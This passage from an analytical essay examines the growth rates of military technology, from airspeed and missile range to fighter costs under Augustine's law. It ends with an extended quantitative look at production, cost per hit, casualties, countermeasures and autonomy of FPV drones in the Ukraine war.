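| May 1965 | YF-12A (US) | 3,332 | 7% |
| July 1976 | SR-71 (US) | 3,530 | 0.5% |

From the Meteor to the YF-12A, the airspeed record grew by 6.5% a year and doubled in 11 years. This was a little faster than its growth before the war, so progress did speed up for two decades after the atomic bomb, mostly because of the jet engine. Growth then nearly stopped. The record set on 28 July 1976 still stands, fifty years later, for crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines, which burn fuel with oxygen from the atmosphere. Even 1976 is a misleadingly late date for the end of growth, because the SR-71, which set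 that record, first flew in 1964 and is a close relative of the YF-12A. If the record had kept growing at 6.5% a year since 1965, it would now be about 160,000 km/h, four times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

Rocket-powered aircraft have gone faster. The X-15, a research aircraft that a B-52 bomber released at high altitude, reached 7,274 km/h with a pilot aboard in October 1967. It never led to an aircraft that an air force could use.

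Heat is the main physical obstacle. Air that piles up against the nose of a fast aircraft is compressed and gets hot, roughly according to this formula:

temperature = outside temperature × (1 + 0.2 × M²)

Temperatures in the formula are in kelvins, and M is the Mach number, the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. High in the atmosphere, where the air is about −56 °C, the formula gives 117 °C at Mach 2, 416 °C at the SR-71's Mach 3.3 and more than 1,000 °C at Mach 5. Ordinary aluminium alloys lose much of their strength well below 400 °C, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mainly of titanium, which was expensive and hard to work.

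Speed also lost much of its military value. In 1960 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane at an altitude that was supposed to protect it, and ballistic missiles were taking over the bomber's most urgent task. Fighter designers began to give up speed for other qualities. The F-35, the newest American fighter in service, reaches about Mach 1.6, or 1,700 km/h, which is slower than the 1956 speed record.

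Airliners also stopped getting faster, even though they don't have to evade enemy fire. IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* puts the speed of intercontinental travel at 35 km/h for the ocean liners of 1900 and 885 km/h for the Boeing 707 of 1958, a rise of 5.6% a year. Airliner speeds have barely changed since. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned too much fuel per passenger for most airlines to want it.

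Warships reached their maximum speed even earlier. The power needed to drive a ship rises at least with the cube of its speed, so going 10% faster takes at least 33% more power. The French destroyer *Le Terrible* reached 45 knots (83 km/h) on trials in 1935, and most destroyers today reach little more than 30 knots. The fastest submarine on record, the Soviet K-222, reached almost 45 knots under water in 1970. It was extremely noisy, a serious fault in a vessel that depends on hiding, and the Soviet Union built only one.

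### Why missiles ran out of distance

The atomic bomb gave governments a reason to pay for very long-range rockets, since one warhead could now justify the cost of the missile. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's rotation, the lowest speed that will let a warhead coast to its target is:

speed = 7.9 km/s × √(2s / (1 + s))

Here s is the sine of half the angle between the launch site and the target, measured at the Earth's centre. The 7.9 km/s is the speed of a satellite in the lowest possible orbit.

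| Range | Speed needed |
|---|---|
| 320 km (the German V-2 of 1944) | 1.7 km/s |
| 5,500 km | 6.1 km/s |
| 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s |
| 15,000 km | 7.7 km/s |
| 20,000 km (the far side of the Earth) | 7.9 km/s |

A missile that can reach the far side of the Earth travels at orbital speed. In May 1960 an American Atlas missile flew about 14,500 kilometres, 45 times as far as a V-2, so range had doubled every 2.9 years since 1944. That left less than half a doubling before the limit of 20,000 kilometres, the distance to the far side of the Earth.

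Missile speed reached its useful limit at the same time. A warhead with a range of 10,000 kilometres moves at about 26,000 km/h, seven times the SR-71's record, and arrives in about half an hour. A flatter path at a higher speed could save some minutes, but above orbital speed a warhead moving level with the ground climbs away from the Earth instead of falling towards it. Missile range is the clearest S-curve in the history of weapons, and its ceiling could have been calculated in advance.

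### Hypersonic gliders

"Hypersonic" means faster than Mach 5, so every intercontinental missile since the 1950s has been hypersonic. The newer weapons called hypersonic can also manoeuvre. A rocket boosts a hypersonic glide vehicle to high speed and releases it. The vehicle then glides through the upper atmosphere, using lift to stay up and to turn. Drag slows it throughout the glide, so it usually arrives more slowly than a ballistic warhead would over the same distance.

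A glider gives the attacker more surprise than a ballistic missile does. Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, a defender can calculate where its warhead will land, but a glider can change course. A glider also flies lower, so the Earth's curve hides it from ground radar for longer. A radar on the ground can see a warhead 1,000 kilometres up from about 3,400 kilometres away, but a glider 50 kilometres up from only about 800 kilometres away. At three kilometres a second, the glider covers that distance in less than four and a half minutes. Satellites that detect heat can see it earlier, so the advantage is smaller against a country that has them.

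Russia says that its Avangard glider has been in service since December 2019, and China showed its DF-17 in a parade in October 2019. The United States is behind. In spring 2025 the Navy test-fired its Conventional Prompt Strike missile, which carries a glider, using the compressed-gas ejection system planned for ships. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that the programme has slipped by at least a year because its technologies are immature. So has the Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile, which uses an air-breathing engine instead of gliding. A Navy programme for a hypersonic anti-ship missile ended its prototype stage early without producing a usable weapon.

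### Augustine's law

In 1967 Norman Augustine, a Pentagon official who later ran Lockheed Martin, noticed that the unit cost of American combat aircraft was rising fourfold every ten years. That is about 15% a year, or a doubling every five years. Defence budgets were growing far more slowly. He extended both trends and predicted that in 2054 the entire defence budget would buy one aircraft.

Augustine based the joke on real data. In the later book version, the data ran from a Wright brothers' aircraft of 1910 to the F-18 of the early 1980s. When the *Defense Acquisition Research Journal* reprinted his original article in 2015, he wrote in a new preface that *The Economist* had found the prediction on track and that he could now set the date at 23 July 2054.

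Johnstone (2022), in *Augustine's Law*, read the growth rates off Augustine's charts, extended them to 2019 and found that the actual figures had not kept to the projected trend.

| United States, 2019 | Augustine's trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| One fighter | $6.24 billion | $146 million |
| Defence budget | $351 billion | $689 billion |
| Gross domestic product | $22.5 trillion | $21.0 trillion |

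The figure for the whole economy is only 7% too high, while the figure for a fighter is 43 times too high. The trend had already failed before 2010. It implies a price of about $880 million for a new fighter in 2005, but the F-22, which entered service that year, cost about $150 million to build, or about $350 million with a share of its development costs.

*Updating Augustine's Law*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the law more strongly. It describes the trend as a roughly tenfold rise every 20 years and argues that prices have kept climbing rapidly. But even at this slower rate, the price of a fighter would have risen from $27 million in 1980 to $1.7 billion by 2016. The F-35, which became ready for combat that year, cost an average of $140 million.

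Johnstone puts cost growth since 1980 at about 4% a year before adjusting for inflation. His conclusion mistakenly describes this growth as "excluding inflation", but he says elsewhere that it is 1.5 times the inflation rate, which leaves a real increase of only about 1.3% a year. At 4%, a fighter in 2054 would cost a little under $600 million, and the defence budget could buy more than a thousand of them.

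Much of Augustine's original 15% was inflation too. Johnstone's preferred comparison removes inflation and adjusts for weight. It also accounts for the savings that come with practice by estimating the cost of the hundredth aircraft of each type. The first three columns below describe an imaginary fighter weighing 30,000 pounds (13.6 tonnes) empty.

| Generation | Average year of entering service | Price in 2018 dollars | Real fighters built per year |
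|---|---|---|---|
| First (early jets) | 1950 | $12.0 million | 510 |
| Second (supersonic, with radar) | 1957 | $21.2 million | 125 |
| Third (several roles) | 1965 | $27.4 million | 110 |
| Fourth (F-15, F-16) | 1977 | $50.7 million | 78 |
| "4.5" (F/A-18E/F) | 1999 | $80.3 million | 39 |
| Fifth (F-22, F-35) | 2011 | $113.2 million | 33 |

Price growth also slowed, from 5.5% a year between the first and fourth generations to 2.4% a year between the fourth and fifth. The gaps between generations lengthened from 7 to 8 to 12 years, and then to 34 years between the fourth and fifth.

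The law applies only between generations. *Augustine, Costs and Defense Industries* points out that unit costs fall within a generation as manufacturers gain experience. The F-35A's price, excluding development costs, fell from about $220 million in the first production batch to under $80 million in the fourteenth.

### Why prices rose

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, studied the problem in the 2000s. It found that aircraft costs had risen by 7 to 12% a year in recent decades, about twice the rate of inflation (*Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes*, 2008). That is well above Johnstone's 4%, probably in part because RAND's period includes the high inflation of the 1970s.

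RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008) separates causes that the armed forces can't control, such as wages and materials, from the features they ask for. Wages explain little of the rise. Sandra Erwin reported at the time that labour costs had risen only slightly faster than inflation, and that most materials, except special metals and avionics (the aircraft's electronics), had kept pace with it. RAND blamed the rise on the demand for stealth, the effort to save weight, and regulations, including those protecting American industry.

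RAND also studied ships and found that the costs of amphibious ships, surface warships, attack submarines and aircraft carriers had all outpaced inflation for decades, as quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *Why Are US Shipbuilding Costs Rising?* Augustine had estimated that the cost of ships and tanks doubled every ten years, or rose 7% a year, about half his rate for aircraft.

High prices force governments to order fewer aircraft, and smaller orders raise the price of each aircraft because it has to carry a larger share of the factory's fixed costs. The Pentagon bought 300 fighters in 1985 and planned to buy 86 in 2025. Johnstone thinks high prices reduce orders more than small orders raise prices. According to Erwin, the RAND study also found that small orders, a popular explanation for rising aircraft prices, are not the main cause.

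Johnstone argues that the higher prices bought better aircraft. He found a close correlation between cost and a performance score, with an R² of 0.85, and concluded that Augustine was wrong to link cost to time instead of performance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because price and performance both rose over time, and any two series that do so will correlate.

Better performance doesn't have to cost more. CSIS cites a 2009 study that found cars and microchips had improved enormously with almost no increase in price. CSIS also cites SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. NASA's cost model put its development cost at almost $4 billion under normal government management, but SpaceX spent about $400 million, including the cost of an earlier rocket. The way governments buy weapons therefore probably accounts for a good part of Augustine's curve.

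The Air Force hopes to escape the exponential rise in fighter costs with uncrewed fighters, which CSIS prices at $25–30 million each, about a tenth of the $300 million once expected for the next crewed fighter. The goal for an earlier project of the same kind was $3 million. The tenfold rise from that goal took eight years, so the price doubled every 2.4 years, twice as fast as under Augustine's law.

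### How long a new weapon takes

Augustine also claimed that development times had stayed the same for 40 years. Johnstone confirms this up to the early 1980s, but the three newest fighters in his data took much longer. One of them, the F/A-18E/F, was largely an improved version of an existing aircraft, so new technology can't fully explain the increase.

GAO's 2026 assessment covers 75 major American programmes. The 43 that had already delivered a first usable capability took an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 have yet to deliver one and are expected to take 149 months on average. The true average will probably be higher, because these figures leave out programmes with no delivery date. HERO's figure of twenty years for an army to master a new weapon is counted from the weapon's arrival, so it comes on top of the development time.

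Some programmes fail after years of development. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate programme from 20 ships to two after more than five years of development. The Air Force's head of procurement recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7 billion.

These are the costliest programmes, so they may be slower than average. A weapon with proven technology can arrive much sooner. The F-15EX, an update of a 1970s fighter, reached full production within five years. Of 40 programmes that entered a fast-track scheme meant to take five years, 18 began with immature technologies, which GAO sees as a main cause of delay.

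Old designs stay in service because militaries replace them slowly. The B-52 bomber first flew in 1952, 49 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and Boeing delivered the last one in 1962. The Air Force is now giving it new engines, which GAO expects to take 14 years from start to first use, in about 2033. The youngest B-52 will then be around 70 years old, and the Air Force plans to fly it into the 2050s.

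### Is speed the wrong measure?

A B-52 can now find its position by satellite, drop guided bombs and release cruise missiles more than 2,000 kilometres from their targets, none of which its designers could have attempted. Since the missile flies the dangerous part of the route, the bomber's speed matters much less. Sensors, software, stealth and communications have improved inside airframes that have hardly changed, so a chart of airspeed leaves out much of the progress since 1965.

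Stealth shows both how large this progress was and how hard it is to measure. An aircraft's radar cross-section is the size it appears to have on radar. By commonly published estimates, it is about 10 square metres for the F-15 of 1976 and 0.001 or less for the F-22 of 2005, although the true figures are secret. That is a 10,000-fold improvement. But a radar signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so the distance at which a radar detects an aircraft depends only on the fourth root of the cross-section:

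detection range ∝ cross-section^(1/4)

The 10,000-fold improvement therefore cuts the detection range to a tenth. Over 29 years, that is a halving about every nine years, slightly faster than airspeed improved in its best two decades. Much of the gain came in one jump, with the F-117 of 1983, so it is poor evidence of steady exponential growth.

The performance score in Johnstone's paper allows a broader test. A 1980 American study rated combat aircraft on payload, range, speed, manoeuvrability, navigation, survivability, and the ability to find and attack targets. An early F-4 fighter scores 10, and an aircraft that scores 20 is supposed to be worth two of them.

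| Generation | Average score | Growth per year since the row above | Score × fighters built per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.9 | | 1,990 |
| Second | 9.6 | 13.7% | 1,200 |
| Third | 13.4 | 4.3% | 1,470 |
| Fourth | 20.2 | 3.5% | 1,580 |

Growth slowed on this scale too, even though it counts electronics as well as speed. Because each generation was built in smaller numbers, the total performance added per year was no higher in the fourth generation than in the first. The scores involve judgement. They show that progress in fighters was already slowing by the 1970s, but they stop before stealth fighters and modern computers, so they don't show whether electronics later reversed the slowdown.

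### O'Hanlon's survey of 29 technologies

In 2000 Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, divided military technology into 29 areas and forecast how fast each would change by 2020, using basic physics, technical literature and advice from weapons laboratories. He expected revolutionary change in only two, computer hardware and software. He rated seven more "high", including radio communications and biological sensors. He rated nearly all the rest "moderate", including most of the technologies that go into vehicles, aircraft, ships and rockets.

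In *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, O'Hanlon (2018) defines what the ratings mean over a 20-year period. These definitions convert easily into growth rates.

| Rating | Improvement in 20 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | A few per cent to about 20% | Up to 0.9% |
| High | 50 to 100% | 2.0 to 3.5% |
| Revolutionary | Makes new battlefield tasks possible | No fixed rate |

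So even a "high" rating means slower growth than airspeed had between 1945 and 1965. In his 2018 retrospective for Brookings, O'Hanlon wrote that he had been mostly right but should have put robotics in the revolutionary group. By then the Pentagon had about 20,000 unmanned vehicles. He also said he had not adequately foreseen how vulnerable computers would make armed forces to cyberattack, which he thought might be the most consequential change of the period.

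O'Hanlon was grading his own forecast, and his count of fields gives jet engines the same weight as software, which now affects almost every weapon. Still, his survey is less prone to cherry-picking than a list of striking inventions, and he judged that only computing and robotics had changed radically.

He expected faster change in 2020–2040 than in the previous twenty years, driven mainly by computing, robotics and artificial intelligence, and to a lesser extent by lasers and hypersonic missiles. Lasers have made some progress since then, and Israel received its first operational Iron Beam, a laser for shooting down rockets and drones, in December 2025. American hypersonic missiles are behind schedule. Robotics, which he had underrated in 2000, has changed warfare the most since he wrote, largely through small drones that cost less than an artillery shell.

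## Drones on the battlefield since 2022

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft with four propellers and a camera. The pilot watches the camera feed through goggles and flies the drone into its target, where it explodes. Ukrainian troops introduced these drones in the spring of 2023, according to Military Times (2024). The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) describes them as a response to a shortage of artillery shells. Ukraine now builds millions of drones a year, and by most estimates drones cause the majority of casualties at the front. The FPV drone is the strongest candidate for a weapon that has brought back the growth rates of the 1940s and 1950s.

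The claim that drone development has been exponential could refer to the number of drones built, the cost of a drone or of a hit, the performance of a single drone, or the time each side takes to adapt to the other's changes. These have changed at very different rates since 2022, so a steep rise in production is not evidence that individual drones are improving as fast.

The word "drone" covers very different machines. *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) distinguishes large reusable aircraft, long-range one-way drones and short-range FPV drones. Large reusable aircraft such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 can cost millions of dollars. Long-range one-way drones such as the Iranian Shahed-136 do much the same job as a cruise missile. Production totals usually combine all three types with small reconnaissance drones.

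### Numbers built

Most published totals come from people with a reason to want them large, and the totals don't all include the same drones. StateWatch, a Ukrainian analytical centre, used data from defence agencies and manufacturers but left out drones ordered by charities, military units and city councils (Interfax-Ukraine, 2025). The Australian Army Research Centre gives a higher figure for 2022 than StateWatch. For later years, *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026) reports the defence ministry's figures, and *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports the president's. The Kyiv Post (2026) gives lower, independent estimates. The highest figure for FPV drones comes from Yegor Firsov, a former member of parliament now in the army, in *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (UA.News, 2026).

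| Year | Ukrainian output | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,200 | StateWatch |
| 2022 | About 5,000 | Australian Army Research Centre |
| 2023 | Several hundred thousand | Ukrainian officials |
| 2024 | 1.7 million | StateWatch |
| 2025 | Over 4 million | Defence ministry |
| 2025 | 4.5 million FPV drones alone | Australian Army Research Centre |
| 2026 | 5–6 million | Independent estimates |
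| 2026 | Over 7 million (plan) | Defence ministry |
| 2026 | 8–9 million FPV drones alone | Firsov |
| 2026 | 10 million (yearly rate in July) | President Zelensky |

By StateWatch's figures, drone output rose about 1,400-fold, from 1,200 in 2022 to 1.7 million in 2024, which is a doubling time of 2.3 months (24 × 0.693 / ln(1,417)). If 2022 output was 5,000, the doubling time was 2.9 months. Output then rose to about 4 million in 2025, doubling in nearly ten months. For 2026, the doubling time would be about nine months if Zelensky is right, 15 months if the ministry just meets its plan, and more than two years if the independent estimates are right.

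Growth therefore slowed sharply after 2024, but it is unclear whether it slowed again in 2026. Deliveries to the armed forces suggest that it didn't. Hubina (2025), in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*, quotes the defence minister at the time as saying that the armed forces received 3 million FPV drones that year, almost two and a half times as many as the year before. The ministry's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million of them. In October 2026 the ministry announced that the agency's drone deliveries were running at almost 3.7 times the level of a year earlier. (That is an increase of almost 270%, not the 370% in the headline of the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026).) If the agency's FPV deliveries rose by the same factor over the whole year, they would reach about 8.9 million, close to Firsov's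 figure. However, deliveries through one agency can also rise because the ministry takes over purchases that charities and individual units used to make.

There are fewer figures for Russia. Vladimir Putin said in September 2024 that Russian forces had received about 140,000 drones in 2023, and in April 2025 that they had received more than 1.5 million in 2024. By his figures, deliveries doubled every three and a half months, at about the same stage as Ukraine's fastest growth. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service expected Russia to build around 2 million FPV drones in 2025. Horowitz and Kahn report a Russian target for 2026 of up to 1,000 Geran-2 drones (Russia's version of the Shahed) a day, or up to 365,000 a year.

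#### Why a production boom levels off

Production of a new weapon starts near zero, so the first factories increase it by an enormous percentage. If Ukrainian output had kept growing as it did from 2022 to 2024, it would have reached 2.4 billion drones in 2026, more than one for every four people on Earth. A country would run short of money, parts, trained pilots or targets long before that.

American aircraft production in the Second World War followed the same course. By commonly published figures, American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. Output tripled from 1940 to 1941, grew by 12% from 1943 to 1944, and collapsed when the war ended. The early tripling in output does not show that the aircraft themselves were improving at 200% a year.

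Money has been the main limit on drone production in Ukraine. According to Janes, Zelensky said in June 2025 that Ukraine could build about 8 million unmanned systems a year but couldn't pay for them. Ukraine built about half that number. By 2026, a deputy defence minister was telling NATO legislators that the industry could build 20 million a year if allies committed enough money. At $500 each, 20 million FPV drones would cost $10 billion, which is a lot for Ukraine but little for its allies combined, so production could rise a good deal.

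Other limits are harder to remove with money. Kasapoglu, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, points out that Ukrainian drones still depend heavily on Chinese sensors, motors, battery cells and rare-earth elements. China could therefore reduce the number of drones Ukraine can build at any time.

Investors have shown little sign of expecting the boom to end soon. The Polish research centre OSW (2025) found that the industry went from a net loss of more than 2 billion hryvnias in 2022 to a profit of more than 4.6 billion in 2023. OSW also counted 41 new companies in aircraft production in 2022, 132 in 2023, 183 in 2024 and 107 in the first four months of 2025. Most of them were drone makers.

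### What a hit costs

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics on its flights. In Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, 43% of sorties ended in a successful hit. His other figures account for most of the failures:

| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Drone hit the right target and exploded | 43% |
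| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31% |
| Drone hit the target but did not explode | About 10% |
| Ukrainian jamming, without warning, brought it down | About 3% |
| Another drone's signal interfered | At least 3% |
| Other causes, such as pilot error or a dead battery | Roughly 10%, the remainder |

These figures leave out missions the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or jamming. If those count as failures, the success rate drops to between 20 and 30%. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them from taking off.

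Each sortie cost about $500 in materials, so each hit cost about $1,160. Jajcay objected that a mortar shell costs less than $100, arrives within five minutes instead of the drone's fifteen, and works in fog and darkness. Most of his team's targets had already been hit by another weapon, and fewer than one sortie in ten did something that only an FPV drone could do.

His price comparison is less damaging than it looks, because it uses the price per shot, not per hit. A mortar crew may need many shells to hit a small target, and at $100 a shell it loses its price advantage after about twelve. He also flew with only one unit in one sector, but a wider study found a similar success rate. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a February 2025 report by the London defence institute RUSI, found that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets.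 At $500 each, that is $1,250 to $2,500 for every drone that reaches its target.

A national estimate gives a similar result. By July 2026, Ukrainian drones had struck more than 800,000 verified targets that year, according to the defence minister (TechRadar, 2026). If Ukraine was building 5 to 10 million drones a year, it had built three to six for every target struck. The number used up per hit was probably lower, because many drones only do surveillance, some are reused and others were still in storage. The ministry's count also includes targets that several drones hit.

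The large gain from FPV drones was a cheaper guided shot. A Javelin, the American shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, costs roughly $200,000 by commonly published figures, 400 times as much as an FPV sortie. Even if destroying a tank takes ten drones, they cost a fortieth as much as one Javelin. The price dropped suddenly, and there is little sign of steady improvement since. Technical progress in this period has often made the drones more expensive. Adding night vision doubled the price of the drones Jajcay used, and so did replacing the radio with 10 kilometres of fibre-optic cable.

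#### Drones against missiles

At long range, the defender usually pays more than the attacker. Horowitz and Kahn put a Shahed at $20,000 to $50,000 and the advanced Patriot missile that may shoot it down at about $4 million, over 100 times the price of a typical Shahed. Even the Coyote, a cheap American interceptor, costs $125,000. Interceptors are also in short supply. Lockheed built about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, while the United Arab Emirates alone reported 689 Iranian drones and 174 ballistic missiles in the first days of the war that began at the end of February 2026.

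The attacker also has to pay for the drones that don't arrive. Ukraine has often shot down up to 80% of a wave of Shaheds. At 80%, and at $35,000 per drone, each Shahed that gets through costs Russia about $175,000, which is still much less than the price of a modern cruise missile. Ukrainian long-range drones do worse, with only about 10% reaching their targets, according to the RUSI study described in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

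Cheap interceptor drones could shift the cost advantage from attackers to defenders. By commonly published figures, Ukrainian interceptors cost a few thousand dollars, about a tenth of the price of a Shahed attack drone. In March 2026, Zelensky offered them to countries under Iranian attack.

### A small charge in the right place

An FPV drone carries at most about 1.5 kilograms of explosive, or 6.3 megajoules if counted as TNT at 4.18 megajoules per kilogram. A standard American 155 mm artillery shell holds about 7 kilograms, more than four times as much. If Ukraine built 10 million FPV drones in a year, their maximum combined payload would equal 15,000 tons of TNT, the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

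The drone is effective because it is accurate, as laser-guided bombs were from 1968. A pilot can steer it through an open hatch or into the entrance of a bunker, where a kilogram of explosive is enough. Jajcay stresses that such strikes are rare, partly because the drone often loses its radio link near the ground, just before impact.

Range has increased, though it is hard to turn the figures into a growth rate. Jajcay's pilots flew up to about 10 kilometres from their targets. Fried's *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* gives about 15 kilometres as typical for small tactical drones. In January 2026 a Ukrainian deputy defence minister described a strike zone 20 kilometres deep and set a goal of 100 kilometres, according to Online.UA's *Ukraine plans to produce over 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). Drones that fly 100 kilometres are mostly bigger and more expensive, so this comparison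 mixes different kinds of weapon, as a chart that runs from rifles to missiles does.

### Who causes the casualties

Artillery caused more casualties than any other weapon in the major wars of the twentieth century, and historians commonly credit it with around 60% of casualties in the two world wars. It also seems to have dominated the first phase of the war in Ukraine. In August 2023, some observers thought it caused 80 to 90% of Ukrainian casualties, according to Military Times (2023).

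Drones overtook it within about two years. RUSI estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. That June, Jajcay thought the usual claim that drones caused 60 to 70% of casualties was broadly accurate. Small Wars Journal attributes 70% of Russian casualties in December 2025 to drones. For 2026, the Kyiv Independent puts the share at about 80% of all casualties, and the Council on Foreign Relations puts it at 75 to 85% of casualties at the front.

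These estimates come from a war in which both sides have reasons to exaggerate, and assigning each casualty to one weapon is partly arbitrary. One drone may find a soldier, a mortar may wound him, and another drone may kill him. Jajcay's team mostly attacked targets that other weapons had already hit, so mortars had probably already wounded some of the soldiers counted as FPV drone casualties. Drones' share of casualties also cannot exceed 100%, so this curve can rise only a little further.

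Total Russian losses are a better test of whether the battlefield has become deadlier. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukraine counted 106,000 Russian losses in 2022, 253,000 in 2023, 430,000 in 2024 and 418,000 in 2025, with about 360,000 projected for 2026. Ukrainian drone output more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, but Russian losses fell by 3%.

Seventy per cent of the losses in 2025 is about 293,000, or roughly 7 casualties for every 100 of the 4 million drones built. For 2026, 80% of the projected losses is 288,000, or 5 casualties per 100 drones if Ukraine builds 5.5 million and 3 if it builds 10 million. Each additional drone therefore seems to cause fewer casualties than the one before, perhaps partly because drones now also attack vehicles, supply dumps and other drones.

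Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, estimated that up to mid-2023 Ukrainian artillery caused about 8 Russian casualties per 100 rounds. Like the drone estimate, his relies on Ukraine's count of Russian losses, so the two are roughly comparable. By these figures, a drone is about as deadly as a shell and much cheaper. At $500 per drone, a casualty in 2025 cost about $7,000. If a 155 mm shell costs $3,000, a low estimate for a Western one, a casualty by artillery cost about $37,000. Drones appear to have cut the cost per casualty roughly fivefold, but this factor is very rough because every input is uncertain.

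### Jammers, cables and interceptors

Each side has found ways to counter the other's drones, but most did not work for long. Euromaidan Press' *Drones rack up 70% of troop losses in the Ukraine war* describes how jammers first blocked the radio link between pilot and drone. Pilots changed frequencies, then used radios that hop between frequencies automatically. Engineers responded with jammers that cover many frequencies at once, and drone makers responded with drones that attack the jammers.

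A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Russia started using these drones in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The cable can snag on trees, makes it hard to turn back or circle, and may lead the enemy to the pilot.

Jajcay's figures show roughly when the cable is worth its price. If the 31% of his team's flights stopped by jamming had succeeded as often as the rest, the overall success rate would have been 43 / (100 − 31), or 62%. A $1,000 fibre-optic drone with that success rate would cost about $1,600 per hit, against $1,160 for the radio version. The fibre-optic drone becomes cheaper per hit only where enemy jammers stop more than half of all radio-controlled flights, which may well happen near well-defended positions. A commander who needs one particular target destroyed will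 also care less about the average cost per hit.

The main steps with reasonably firm dates are these:

| Date | Change | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Ukraine receives American satellite-guided rockets | Russia jams the satellite signals, routinely by August 2023 |
| Spring 2023 | Ukraine introduces FPV drones | Both sides build jammers |
| May 2024 | Ukrainian FPV pilots regularly ram Russian reconnaissance drones | Russia tries to make its drones harder to catch |
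| 2024 | Russia flies drones by fibre-optic cable | Ukraine hunts the pilots and builds its own |
| Early 2025 | Russian drones systematically attack supply roads | Ukraine hangs nets over the roads |
| January 2026 | Russia fits many drones with Starlink satellite terminals | Russia loses access to Starlink |

Federico Borsari, who wrote the 2024 Military Times article, confirmed almost 650 interceptions by Ukrainian FPV drones between May and early December that year, or about 90 a month. The Institute for the Study of War in Washington described the Russian attacks on roads in early 2025 in an assessment. Its later report, *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, describes how satellite links extended the range of Russian FPV drones.

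These intervals are shorter than the roughly 20 years that armies took to master earlier weapons, or the 11 years that major American programmes now take to deliver a weapon. FPV drones became perhaps the deadliest weapon at the front within about two years of their introduction. The American LUCAS, a copy of the Shahed, went through the Pentagon's buying process in 18 months. Both started from existing designs, since hobbyists had already developed racing drones and Iran had already designed the Shahed.

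It is much less clear that the intervals are still shrinking. Russia's fibre-optic drones came about a year after the first FPV drones, and Starlink terminals came more than a year after that. The list leaves out hundreds of small changes to software and radio frequencies, some of which take weeks. Nobody seems to have published a consistent record of them.

In the first eight months of 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and military equipment, more than six a day, according to UA.News. This number is hard to interpret because most of the models are probably variations on existing designs. Fast adaptation brings little lasting gain if the other side adapts equally fast. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* argues that Ukraine used to lead in tactical adaptation and Russia in strategic adaptation, but that this is probably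 no longer true because Russia has become better at learning.

### What the drones do by themselves

Automatic terminal guidance is the most widely documented form of autonomy in small attack drones. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks the target on the screen. Software then tracks the marked patch from one video frame to the next and steers the drone towards it, even if the radio link fails. This helps in the final seconds, when a jammer near the target is strongest and the ground blocks the signal. Jajcay's pilots lacked this software, so they pointed the drone at the target from above and hoped that momentum would carry it there.

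Both armies were using such guidance by 2024, though only in a small minority of drones. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year, enough for about 1% of the 3 million FPV drones that Ukrainian forces received in 2025. Other companies also supply kits, so the share of drones with guidance was higher, but most pilots still steered their drones all the way to the target. The contract was worth about $50 million, or $1,500 a kit, which is three times the price of Jajcay's whole sortie.

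Software has also taken over parts of navigation. Some long-range drones compare the ground below with stored images when they lose the satellite signal. Ukraine's security service said that drones in its attack on Russian airbases in June 2025 could continue along a planned route if they lost contact with their pilots. Three months later the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times. People chose the targets, and the software let small groups of drones, typically three, coordinate the timing of their strikes autonomously.

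Claims about large autonomous swarms long predate the evidence for them. In *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, Pettyjohn (2024) was already disputing headlines that described swarms hunting for enemies and choosing what to attack. In October 2026, the Kyiv Independent listed a British agreement to share battlefield data with Ukraine for developing AI drone swarms. By late 2026, the well-documented uses of autonomy were still navigation, target tracking and coordination in small groups, usually after a person had picked the target, though secret systems may do more.

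### Revolution or continuity?

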